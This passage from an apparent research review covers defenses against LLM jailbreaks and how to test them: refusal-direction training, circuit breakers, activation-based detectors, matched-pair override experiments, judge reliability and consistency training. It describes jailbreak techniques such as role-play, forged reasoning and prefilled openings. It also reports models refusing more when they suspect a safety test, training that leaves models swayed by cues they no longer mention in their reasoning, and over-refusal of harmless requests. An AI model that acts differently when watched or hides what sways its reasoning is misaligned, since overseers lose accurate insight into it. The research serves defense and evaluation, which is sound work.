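If attacks succeed by lowering a refusal feature, a model should be safer if it can refuse without that feature. Yu and colleagues trained models to do this, in a method they call refusal feature adversarial training. During fine-tuning they removed the feature from the activations on some of the harmful requests and trained the model to refuse anyway. The model changes as it learns, so they recomputed the feature every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Harmless examples kept the model useful, and after training they left the activations alone. These are the attack success rates:

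| Model | Training | Adversarial suffix | PAIR | Refusal feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None added | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary refusals | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusals with the feature removed | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | None added | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary refusals | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Refusals with the feature removed | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% |

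Both kinds of training used the same harmful requests, so the extra protection comes from removing the feature. Llama's score on a conversation test fell from 7.24 to 6.98 out of 10, and Mistral answered 88.4% of harmless but alarming-looking requests, down from 92.4%.

The method also needs little computation. Other forms of adversarial training search for a damaging input or disturbance at each step, and one of them needed about 1,700 times as much computation. But two of the methods that need more computation made Llama slightly more resistant to suffix attacks. Some suffix attacks still worked on the trained model, often when they led it to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the feature from ordinary English instructions, so the training may not have covered those cases.

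Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, depend less on the model refusing. Training moves the activations on harmful inputs away from their original values, so that the model can no longer carry out the processing that produces a harmful answer.

HARC aims to make recognition of harm lead to refusal. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the activations and the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction, and p_ref the similarity to the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. For a harmful prompt, the penalty is

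max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

which is zero only when both signals reach a chosen level, m. For a harmless prompt the penalty is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which discourages both signals. Chua and colleagues apply the same penalties to answers, so that a model that missed the harm in the prompt has a second chance to stop. They also train the model on refusals and penalise changes to its replies to harmless prompts.

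They compared HARC with several other methods, including ordinary fine-tuning on the same data:

| Model | Version | Average success of four attacks | CodeAttack success | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 27.7% | 11.3% | 66.6% |
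| Llama 3.1 8B | HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Circuit breakers | 50.9% | 39.2% | 5.7% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% | 71.7% |

HARC greatly reduced the success of most attacks without the over-refusal that ordinary fine-tuning caused. It did much less against CodeAttack. This fits the measurements of the original models, since strengthening an existing harm signal can do little when the model represents the request as harmless. The improvement was greater in a larger Llama model with 70 billion weights, but CodeAttack still succeeded 24.2% of the time, down from 68.8%.

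These results do not establish that HARC made recognition cause refusal. The penalty is a sum of two terms, and a model can satisfy it by raising each signal independently. The harmfulness and refusal directions did become more alike in the trained layers. But versions that applied the penalty only to prompts or only to answers resisted attacks about as well as the full method, and applying it to both mainly reduced over-refusal. The second chance to stop may therefore contribute less to robustness than the theory suggests.

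Someone with access to the weights could also easily undo HARC by fine-tuning the model on about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues did not test prompt attacks by people who knew how the defence worked, and such attackers could look for requests that raise neither signal.

### Detecting jailbreaks from activations

A model's internal harm signal can also be used to filter prompts without retraining the model. Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless instructions. On jailbreaks that used persuasion against Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Qwen2 had complied with these prompts even though its activations often indicated that they were harmful. In the quarter that Latent Guard got wrong, Qwen2's activations may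 not have represented the harm, or Latent Guard may have measured it poorly.

Kadali and Papalexakis used activations to decide which layers to skip. Their method breaks the activations from many prompts into a small number of recurring patterns and trains a classifier on those patterns for each layer. For each new prompt, it skips the layers where the prompt's activations most resemble those of a jailbreak. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training already removed, this blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. They chose that version so that the model's own refusals would not obscure the effect. The result therefore does not show how much the method would add to a model with working safety training.

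### What a harm signal leaves uncertain

Researchers often take harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, which may differ in length, topic and phrasing as well as harm. A direction measured at the last token of an instruction could also partly reflect whether the instruction ends in a question mark, a full stop or a particular kind of word. The role probes described earlier avoided this problem by putting identical text under different tags. Researchers can't do quite the same for harm, because changing whether a request is harmful means changing its words. They can at least use prompts from one source that match in form and differ by only a few words.

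Steering experiments need controls too, because a large enough disturbance in almost any direction may change a model's behaviour. Yu and colleagues compared their refusal feature with 99 random directions of the same length. Refusal features from the last few layers were among the most effective at making a harmful answer more likely relative to a refusal. This is a fairly weak test, since most random directions have little to do with any behaviour. Wang and colleagues used a stricter control in their sycophancy experiment, comparing against other features that the model had learned. Few studies of harm and refusal directions have used a control that strict.

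Most of these studies also used open models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and usually one copy of each. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, show why one copy may not be enough. They gave the same safety training to 150 small models and measured how often each complied with 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Two models that shared a pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. When models had the same pretraining data but different random seeds, the correlation fell to 0.811.

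Chang and colleagues found that the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that differed in pretraining seed. They did not compare harm or refusal directions, and their models had only about a billion weights. Still, if chance events in pretraining determine which jailbreaks work, they may also determine which signal a jailbreak suppresses. Researchers would then need to test a finding such as "PAIR suppresses the harm signal" on several separately trained models before treating it as a fact about the attack.

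A real harm signal may also have little influence on the model's answer. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report on an open model, took harmfulness directions from different stages of training and used them to steer the finished chat model. Directions from late in pretraining had modest effects, and those from any later stage worked much better. A model may therefore learn to represent harm before it learns to act on it. To show that a jailbroken model used the signal, researchers have to change the signal during the jailbreak and see whether the answer changes, as Yong and Bach did with perceived harm in a model's reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model may have registered the harm without using it in deciding to comply.

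## Controlled tests that tell the failures apart

Few people who come across an override can inspect the model's activations, but anyone with access to the model can change the prompt one feature at a time and count how often the model complies. This also takes a few thousand prompts and a reliable way to grade the replies.

### Changing one feature

The tester starts with harmful requests that the model refuses when they are asked plainly. For each request, the tester writes a second version that adds one feature: social pressure, a stated purpose, a distinctive style or position, or the first words of the answer. Both versions in this matched pair ask for the same harmful content, so topic and severity can't explain a difference in compliance.

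Because answers vary between attempts, it helps to send each version several times. Let pᵢ(X) be the share of replies to request i that comply when feature X is present, and pᵢ(0) the share when the request is plain. Over n requests, the effect of the feature is

E(X) = (1/n) · Σᵢ [pᵢ(X) − pᵢ(0)].

If the model complies with a request in 1 of 10 plain attempts and in 4 of 10 with praise added, praise raises the compliance rate for that request by 30 percentage points.

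Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, used this design on nine commercial models. In the door-in-the-face technique, which comes from social psychology, someone makes an extreme request, lets the other person refuse, and then asks for less. Jordan's final request was always for an unflattering opinion, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Only the turn before it varied, and it was either absent, an extreme version of the same request, an extreme request on another topic, or a harmless factual question. Each model received each of 60 requests ten times per condition.

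After the extreme version, Claude Opus 5's compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. The technique is a weak jailbreak, since it produced no significant gain on requests that models had refused in public benchmarks, and the experiment is more useful as an example of careful design.

An extreme request on an unrelated topic raised Opus 5's compliance by 16.8 points, compared with 38.3 for the full technique in the same run, so almost half the gain came from having just received an extreme request and the rest from the user asking for less. Jordan also checked whether the models had refused the extreme request. Opus 5 had clearly refused it only 57.5% of the time, and when it had given some or all of the answer, it nearly always complied with the smaller request too. In conversations with a clear refusal, the gain was still 27 to 34 points, depending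 on the weighting.

The plain condition has to be part of the same run, because a model that refused a request once may answer it on the next attempt. A tester who compares old refusals with new replies will mistake this variation for an effect of the condition being tested. The benchmark requests were chosen because models sometimes refused them and sometimes answered. Compliance was 42.3% during selection and 23.1% when Jordan measured it again with the same prompts.

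Adding requests usually improves precision more than repeating the same ones. For Opus 5, the 95% confidence interval was about ±19 points with 10 requests asked ten times each, and ±13 with 60 requests asked once each. Asking all 60 ten times each narrowed it only to ±9. Jordan calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing a random set of requests from the original 60, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the effect varied.

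Another useful control is a harmless twin of each request, with the same topic and form but no harmful goal. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested both twins with the same role-play prompts. If a cipher stops a model from answering the harmless twin, a low rate of harmful compliance may only mean that the model couldn't read the message.

### What each explanation predicts

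The table below compares five explanations for an override. Reframing has two columns, one for a model that fails to detect the harm and one for a model that detects it but accepts the stated purpose. The first four rows show how compliance should change, and a dash means little or no change. An asterisk marks a result that at least two explanations share, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

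| Test | Deference to the user | Harm missed | Purpose accepted | Source misread | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add pressure but no new reason | Rises | – | – | – | – |
| State a purpose neutrally | – | Rises* | Rises* | – | – |
| Keep the meaning, remove the style | – | Falls* | – | Falls* | – |
| Move the same added words to another role | Falls* | – | – | – | Falls* |
| Ask separately whether the request is harmful | Harmful* | Harmless | Harmful* | Harmful* | Harmful* |
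| Let the model restart its answer | Complies* | Refuses* | Complies* | Complies* | Refuses* |

Only two results in the table each point to a single explanation: compliance rises under pressure alone, or the model calls a harmful request harmless. The other explanations need a combination of results. If a neutral purpose raises compliance and the model still calls the request harmful, it has probably accepted the purpose. If removing the style stops the attack but the model recognises the harm throughout, it has probably misread the source.

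In the style test, the tester rewrites the added text in ordinary prose but keeps the argument the same, as Ye and colleagues did with forged reasoning. If compliance falls, that result alone doesn't identify the cause, because the odd wording could have either hidden the harm or imitated a trusted source.

The role test should move only the added words, since a model that tracks roles may ignore a whole request placed in a tool result because no user made it. A supplied opening can move from the assistant's turn to the user's message, and an appeal can move from the user's message to a tool result. A model that misreads sources should comply about as often after the move, because it identifies the source by style rather than by the role tag. The prediction for deference is the least certain in this row, since some models give more weight to outside sources than to users.

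The restart test may not distinguish continuation from a failure to recognize harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* opened a new assistant turn partway through an answer, with the harmful text still visible. With 500 tokens of a harmful answer in place, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time without the restart and 79–94% with it, across four sets of requests. This is consistent with continuation, but the restart also helped against automated jailbreaks that supply no opening, perhaps because the half-written answer revealed harm that the prompt had concealed. If so, a model that had missed the harm in the prompt would also recover after a restart.

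These predictions are for cases with only one failure mode. A model can have several weaknesses, and a feature can work through more than one of them.

### Attacks that combine features

Real jailbreaks usually combine techniques. In the human red-teaming exercise described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), annotators gave most attempts more than one technique label, and role-play was the most common technique in the combinations. Testing each technique alone can miss most of what such an attack does.

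The interaction measures what two features add together beyond their separate effects:

I(A, B) = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B).

If praise adds 5 points, a stated purpose adds 10, and the two together add 15, the interaction is zero. If together they add 40, the interaction is 25 points.

Chowdhury and colleagues divided role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario, and a suffix with the task, rules and output instructions. They tested all eight combinations on four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. With no persona, adding the scenario to the suffix raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points on average, and adding the suffix to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Each had a smaller effect without the other. Adding the persona to both raised compliance by another 12.4 points, the smallest of the three increases.

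The suffix contained several kinds of instruction, and we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered. Finding out would take another round of tests that vary them separately. Testing every combination of k features takes 2ᵏ conditions, or 32 for five features. A smaller design tests the plain request, each feature alone, the full attack, and the full attack with each feature removed in turn, which takes 12 conditions for five features.

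Removing a feature from an attack can give a different answer from adding it. If the attack needs two features, removing either one stops it, although neither works alone. If either feature is enough, removing just one makes no difference, so a tester who only removed features one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a model has started to comply with harmful requests when people present them as research, flatter the model, and insist. A tester takes 200 requests that the model normally refuses and sends each one once under each of five conditions. The figures in this example are invented.

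| Condition | Requests complied with | Difference from plain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 4 (2%) | – | – |
| Praise and insistence | 10 (5%) | +3 points | −0.1 to +6.1 |
| Research purpose, stated neutrally | 36 (18%) | +16 | +10.6 to +21.4 |
| Purpose, praise and insistence | 90 (45%) | +43 | +36.0 to +50.0 |
| Agreeable opening supplied | 8 (4%) | +2 | −0.8 to +4.8 |

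With one reply per condition, each request's difference is 1 if the feature turned a refusal into compliance, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if nothing changed. Pressure turned eight refusals into compliance and two compliant replies into refusals, so the average is 6/200, or 3 percentage points. The interval is this average ± 1.96 · s/√200, where s, the standard deviation of the differences, is about 0.22.

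The interaction between purpose and pressure is 43 − 16 − 3 = 24 points. Calculating it for each request gives an interval of 16 to 32 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Pressure alone and the agreeable opening each have at most a small effect, so simple deference and simple continuation are poor explanations for this override. The research purpose matters, but the model may have either failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and complied because of the stated purpose. To find out which, the tester shows the model the 36 successful research prompts again in new conversations and asks only whether each request is harmful. The model answers yes for 33 of them. Most likely, it can recognise the harm but gives the research purpose too much weight, and does so more often under pressure. Training it only to resist flattery would address the 3-point effect but might leave the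 research purpose just as effective.

Pressure and purpose could produce this interaction without sharing a mechanism, because each may add more percentage points when the other has already made compliance more likely. Suppose each feature multiplies the odds of compliance by a fixed factor. Pressure raises the odds from 2:98 to 5:95, a factor of about 2.6, and purpose raises them by a factor of about 10.8. Multiplying the plain odds by both factors predicts 36% compliance, while adding the effects in percentage points predicts only 21%. The observed 45% is higher than 36%, but the prediction depends on only four compliant replies in the plain condition and ten under pressure, so the gap could easily be chance.

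Other results remain ambiguous even with good data. Suppose another model, again with invented figures, complies 60% of the time when its answer begins with a forged safety assessment. The rate falls to 15% if the assessment is rewritten in ordinary prose, 12% if the original wording is moved to the user's message, and 5% with both changes, so the attack needs both the style and the position. The model may have taken the text for its own reasoning, or it may be especially likely to continue text that looks like an approved answer. Even a role probe could give the same reading under both explanations, because text in the assistant's turn has the assistant's role tag. The tester can report that style and position interact by 38 points but can't tell which explanation is right.

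### Comparisons that mislead

Many comparisons change two things at once. In Chowdhury and colleagues' first comparison, four models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of plain requests, but between 0% and 10.4% under role-play. For three of the models, the plain prompts had a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of role-play. Their tests of all eight combinations kept the system message the same.

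Length is easier to control. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which tested political requests, matched prompts about organising with prompts about acting alone, and the average difference in word count over 108 pairs was zero. A tester can also replace the pressure or purpose with neutral text of the same length. But neutral text can itself affect compliance, which fell by 3.7 to 34.5 points on all nine models in Jordan's main experiment when they answered a harmless question first. Using that condition as the baseline would have reversed or otherwise changed the conclusion for five of them. The plain request is the right baseline for testing whether a feature overrides a refusal, and neutral text helps to show whether any added words would have done the same.

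A reframed request may also ask for something less harmful. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable content, such as instructions or scripts, and rewrote them as requests for explanations of the same topics. Models answered 263 of them every time. These answers aren't overrides, because the rewritten requests asked for something different. Counting only refusals would make the reframing look extremely effective.

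Asking a model whether a request is harmful can distort the test if the question and the request are in the same conversation. If the question comes first, it may make the model more cautious, and if it comes second, the model may rate the harm to fit the answer it already gave. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) avoids this by asking for a harm rating and a prediction of refusal in one conversation and collecting the real answer in a new one. Asking about both the plain request and the full prompt is also useful. If the model rates the plain request harmful and the full prompt harmless, the added feature probably changed its judgement.

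This test also needs harmless twins, because a model that calls everything harmful hasn't shown that it can recognise harm. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, asking Gemma 2 9B whether its previous response was harmful caught at least 95% of the harmful openings. The check also stopped 20.6% of a set of harmless but alarming-looking prompts, while the model refused 14.0% without it.

A sentence in a model's stated reasoning that sounds like the cause of its behaviour may only accompany that behaviour. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied remarks in which Qwen3-32B supposed that someone was testing it. When they cut the reasoning off just before such a remark and let the model continue, it made the same kind of remark again 66% of the time. The prompt and earlier reasoning had evidently already made the remark likely. Models can also be poor at predicting their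 own refusals. When Jordan asked Opus 5 to write questions that it would refuse, only 22.5% met the test for refusal, compared with 70% of those another model wrote after seeing examples.

Suspecting a test can change how often a model refuses. Zhuang and Aranguri ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they often led it to mention a test. It refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning mentioned no test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of its safety. Some of the gap arose because different prompts raised different suspicions. When every prompt was weighted equally, the refusal rate was 38.8% with no test mentioned and 73.6% with a safety test mentioned. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted remarks about testing into the reasoning, but the paper contradicts itself on whether this raised or lowered compliance, so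 the correlation is the more usable result.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort a matched-pair comparison if the added feature makes the prompt look more like a test. Clumsy flattery might do this, and the extra suspicion could cancel out a real tendency to defer. This is one possible reason the untrained models in Wang and colleagues' sycophancy experiment refused more often under pressure. Dropping every reply that mentions a test doesn't solve the problem, because the feature may have affected which replies mention one, and a model may suspect a test without saying so.

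It is better to deliberately vary how much the model suspects a test. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes a design for psychology experiments in which half the prompts name the experiment and half present the same task as routine work. A tester could use a similar pair of framings, each with and without praise or a stated purpose. If praise raises compliance only when the prompt looks routine, suspicion was hiding the effect of praise in the other prompts.

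External filters can also distort the comparison. On 7,664 benchmark prompts given to Opus 5, a separate classifier stopped the model 794 times, and the model itself wrote 790 clear refusals. A feature that gets requests past the filter can raise compliance even if the model's own decisions don't change. The tester should record blocked requests separately and compare the model's replies only for requests that got through in every condition. Dropping blocked replies from just one condition would mean comparing different sets of requests.

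### Judges and what they count as compliance

When there are thousands of replies, researchers usually have another model, called a judge, score them. The choice of judge can change the result more than the attack does. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) used two judges to score the same 12 million replies from a small Qwen model. The success rate per reply was 4.4% with one judge and 0.3% with the other.

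Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six common evaluators, as such judging methods are also called, with human labels. They differ in what they count as a success:

- HarmBench uses a classifier trained to recognise a described harmful behaviour.
- JailbreakBench asks a model for one overall verdict.
- JailbreakRadar requires new, relevant content, but accepts incomplete or fictionalised help.
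- StrongReject gives refusals zero and scores other replies on how specific and convincing they are.
- JADES divides the harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each.
- JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of a reply before judging them.

Mu used the same underlying model for the five evaluators that need one. The human labels came from JailbreakQR, which has 400 replies, and JailMeter-Eva, which has 330 replies, none of them outright refusals. Precision is the share of replies marked as successes that are real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the evaluator marks. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high.

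| Evaluator | F1 on JailbreakQR | F1 on JailMeter-Eva |
|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92.5% | 89.3% |
| StrongReject | 89.8% | 85.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 81.2% | 69.6% |

HarmBench scored 88.5% on the first dataset and came third on both. JADES also wrongly marked the fewest failed attacks as successes, 5.8% on JailbreakQR and 3.9% on JailMeter-Eva. The weaker evaluators looked better on accuracy. JailbreakBench correctly judged 85.5% of the replies in JailMeter-Eva, but only 73 of the 330 were real successes, so an evaluator that called every attack a failure would have been right 78% of the time. About a third (35%) of the replies that JailbreakBench marked as successes were actually failures.

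Evaluators that break the judgement into parts did better in this comparison, though both datasets are small and in English. JADES may have an advantage on JailbreakQR because the same researchers created both, but it also came first on the other dataset.

Other audits are less encouraging. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 596 replies. The HarmBench classifier found 97.4% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were not harmful. Three small chat models used as judges flagged fewer harmless replies but missed far more harmful ones, finding only 5.9%, 17.4% and 64.8% of them. Gao didn't tune the chat models' instructions, so better wording might have helped.

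*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human-checked labels and found that four safety judges did only slightly better than chance on replies to attacks. This is partly because the researchers kept only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals and left many deceptive cases. The result still matters for attacks that generate thousands of replies and keep any that a judge flags, because they also keep the replies it flags by mistake. In one comparison, such an attack had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so agreement between them doesn't guarantee accuracy.

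A matched comparison protects against some of these errors. Let p be the true compliance rate, r the judge's recall, and f the share of non-compliant replies that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

m = r · p + f · (1 − p).

If r and f are the same in both conditions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (r − f). A poor judge therefore shrinks a real effect but doesn't create an effect where none exists. With r = 0.17 and f = 0.01, a real effect of 40 points would appear as about 6 points.

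The protection fails if the judge's errors depend on the feature. Suppose a model never complies, with or without a fictional setting, but the harmless stories it writes in that setting sound sinister, and the judge wrongly flags 12% of them compared with 2% of ordinary refusals. The test will show an effect of 10 percentage points when the true effect is zero. Jordan found that how often two judges disagreed did vary by condition. On the benchmark requests, they disagreed about 18.3% of replies to plain requests and 11.1% of replies that followed an earlier turn.

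Jordan's judges came from different companies than the model under test, saw only the final request and the reply, and didn't know the condition. A reply counted as compliance only if both judges said so. If a request is disguised, the judge should see the plain version so that the disguise doesn't mislead the judge too. People should also label a random sample of replies from every condition, including replies the judge marked as safe. The tester can then estimate r and f separately for each condition and calculate the true rate as p = (m − f)/(r − f). Multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, as Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* do, removes false alarms but leaves out the harmful replies the judge missed.

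## Training models to ignore misleading cues, and whether the effect carries over

Researchers can use matched pairs of prompts to train a model as well as to test it. If a model refuses a plain request but complies once someone adds a fictional setting, its refusal shows how it should have answered the second version. Consistency training uses such pairs to teach the model to ignore the misleading cue. Researchers have applied this method to hints about quiz questions, to jailbreaks, and to replies whose opening words are supplied for the model. They can also train a model against one of these failures and measure the others to help check whether the failures share a cause.

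### The output and activation versions

James Chua and colleagues introduced the output version in 2024, to stop hints in a prompt from biasing a model's reasoning. It has three steps:

1. Write a clean prompt, x, and a second prompt, x′, that adds a misleading cue.
2. Let the model answer the clean prompt, and keep its answer, y.
3. Train the model to give that answer to the prompt with the cue, by minimising −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

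This training uses the same penalty as supervised fine-tuning, but the model writes its own examples. If the developer changes the rules about what to refuse and retrains the model on them, the next examples it writes will follow the new rules.

Suppose the clean prompt asks whether the capital of Australia is (A) Sydney or (B) Canberra, and the model answers B. The second prompt adds "I'm fairly sure it's A", which lowers the probability of B to 0.4. The penalty on the token B is then −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. If training raises the probability of B to 0.95, the penalty falls to about 0.05. For a jailbreak, x is the plain harmful request, y is the model's refusal, and x′ is the same request inside the jailbreak.

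Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, added an activation version, which ignores the answer and works on the model's internal state as it reads the prompt. It minimises

‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

averaged over layers and tokens, where h is the activations of the model in training and h₀ is those of a frozen copy of the original. If the activations at some token were (3, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 2) with the cue, the penalty there would be 2² + 1² = 5.

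This comparison needs the same token in both prompts. Irpan and colleagues used only the text that both prompts end with, because matching every position made training unstable. That shared ending includes the whole question if the hint about Sydney comes first, but little more than the template tokens if the hint comes last. The activation version should therefore be weaker against jailbreaks that add text at the end.

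A preliminary experiment had suggested that matching activations would work. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B questions that included a wrong suggestion from the user, and overwrote its activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. When they overwrote only a single layer, the figure was 65%, so the suggestion evidently influenced the answer through many layers.

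### Fewer jailbreaks and more refusals

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from a public benchmark and disguised them with role-play, added strings and long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. The largest model they trained was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off.

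| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Average attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.8% | 47.2% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Activation version | 52.2% | 24.0% | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Output version | 2.9% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both together | – | – | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The output version stopped almost all of the attacks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. Those requests were all ones that looked harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The test included only 191 of them, and the 95% interval for the share that the output version did not refuse runs from 66.5% to 83.8%.

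The refusals suggest that the model did not simply learn to ignore the disguise. In one of the two harmless sets, innocent requests are written in the style of attacks. The original model answered 98.1% of them and the output version 73.1%, but a model that ignored the style would have kept answering. Every training example paired the disguise with a refusal, so the model could do well by treating the disguise itself as a reason to refuse. This can't fully explain the refusals, because the model also refused more requests in the other harmless set, which has no disguise. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless requests with ordinary answers would reduce the problem, and some of their milder training settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

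The two versions did about equally well on sycophancy. Gemma 3 27B resisted a user's wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after the output version and 80.1% after the activation version. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0% and improved only to 89.2% and 86.7%, respectively. The two versions seem to work differently. In Gemma 3 4B, output training moved the activations on the two prompts further apart, and activation training barely reduced the output penalty.

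Using the model's own answers mattered less than the theory suggests. When the researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on refusals written by its predecessor, attacks succeeded 12.6% of the time on average, and the model still answered 85.1% of the harmless requests. This is a different trade-off between safety and helpfulness, but not clearly a worse one. But in the sycophancy experiment, where the training answers came from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's score on a general knowledge test fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

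### Cues that deserve some weight

A user's hint is sometimes right, and a model that has learned to ignore all hints will ignore the correct ones too. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether this happens. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same multiple-choice questions with four versions of consistency training: the output version, the activation version, one that matches what each attention head attends to, and a rate-matching version described below. They recorded their predictions before running each experiment, and 14 of 27 came true.

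They measured two drops. The harmful drop is the fall in how often a wrong hint spoils an answer the model would otherwise get right, and the helpful drop is the fall in how often a correct hint rescues one it would otherwise get wrong. They decided that a selective model should have a helpful drop no more than half the harmful one. In fact the helpful drop was larger in every case, by a factor of 1.10 to 1.32 on Gemma and 1.24 to 1.36 on Llama. (The output version on Llama had a ratio of 3.55, but only because it barely reduced the harm from wrong hints.)

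Those figures compare different questions. In a stricter test, Gupta and colleagues added hints to questions that the model got wrong without one. Each hint named either the correct answer or a different wrong answer. Training reduced the influence of both kinds of hint by nearly the same amount, with differences between −2 and +7 percentage points.

The training objective rewards this, because every version's penalty is lowest when the hint has no effect, and the hint was wrong in 80% of the training examples. Gupta and colleagues tried to repair the output version by changing the answers it learned from. In one variant, they kept the model's answer if it was right, corrected it if only the hint was right, and dropped the other questions. This preserved more of the model's response to good hints, but also more of its response to bad ones.

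The training's effect also depended on where the hint appeared. During training, the hint always came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, the activation and attention versions removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence. Training the output version with hints in four positions made it work at the end as well, but on Llama this halved the benefit at the front. An attacker who can choose where to put a cue would presumably find a position where the training works poorly.

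None of these questions involved harmful requests, to which the objection only partly applies. A role-play frame never makes a request for a nerve agent acceptable, so a model can safely ignore the frame. But a nurse's mention of her job, or a company's authorisation for a security test, can change the right answer. Consistency training on pairs that include such claims would teach a model to disregard them whether or not they were true. Ma and colleagues found the same problem with a different method, which trained models to stand firm but also made them reject justified corrections.

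Other training objectives may work better. Gupta and colleagues point to work by Qian Wang and colleagues (2026), who gave models hints that were right half the time and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The models still did well when the hint was right. This approach needs an answer key, which consistency training was meant to avoid. For harmful requests, someone would have to decide which contexts justify an answer and how much to trust them.

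### Cues the model stops mentioning

The output version may teach a model to leave the cue out of its reasoning while still being influenced by it, which a test of final answers would miss. This can happen if the model is trained to reproduce, word for word, its answer to a clean prompt, since that answer never mentions the cue.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested whether consistency training makes Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b less likely to mention the cues that sway them. On questions where adding a cue had switched the model's answer to the suggested one, models trained with the output version of consistency training mentioned the cue much less often than the original models did. A control model given the same training without cues mentioned it about as often as before, so the consistency objective itself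 caused the change. This would make it harder to notice from a model's reasoning that a user's argument had swayed it.

Their alternative matches how often a behaviour occurs and leaves the wording free. The model answers each prompt many times. Let p be the share of its answers that follow the cue when the cue is present, p₀ the share that give the same option when it is absent, and T equal 1 for an answer that follows the cue and 0 otherwise. The reward for each answer is

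−(p − p₀)(T − p).

If the model picks the suggested option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, the reward is −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21 for an answer that follows the cue and −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14 for any other answer. Both rewards approach zero as the two rates converge.

Rate matching reduced cue-following on kinds of cue that the training had not included. The reduction was as large as the output version's on Llama, and larger on gpt-oss-20b. The models mostly kept mentioning the cues, although gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained kind less. Rate matching needed only 64 questions, versus 2,048 for the output version, but it had to generate 256 answers for each.

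Rate matching does not solve the selectivity problem. In the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, it carried over best to new kinds of cue but was no better at distinguishing right hints from wrong ones. Part of its advantage on Gemma arose because the trained model answered D to 54% of questions that had no hint, so hints for other letters were less likely to work.

### When the clean answer is bad

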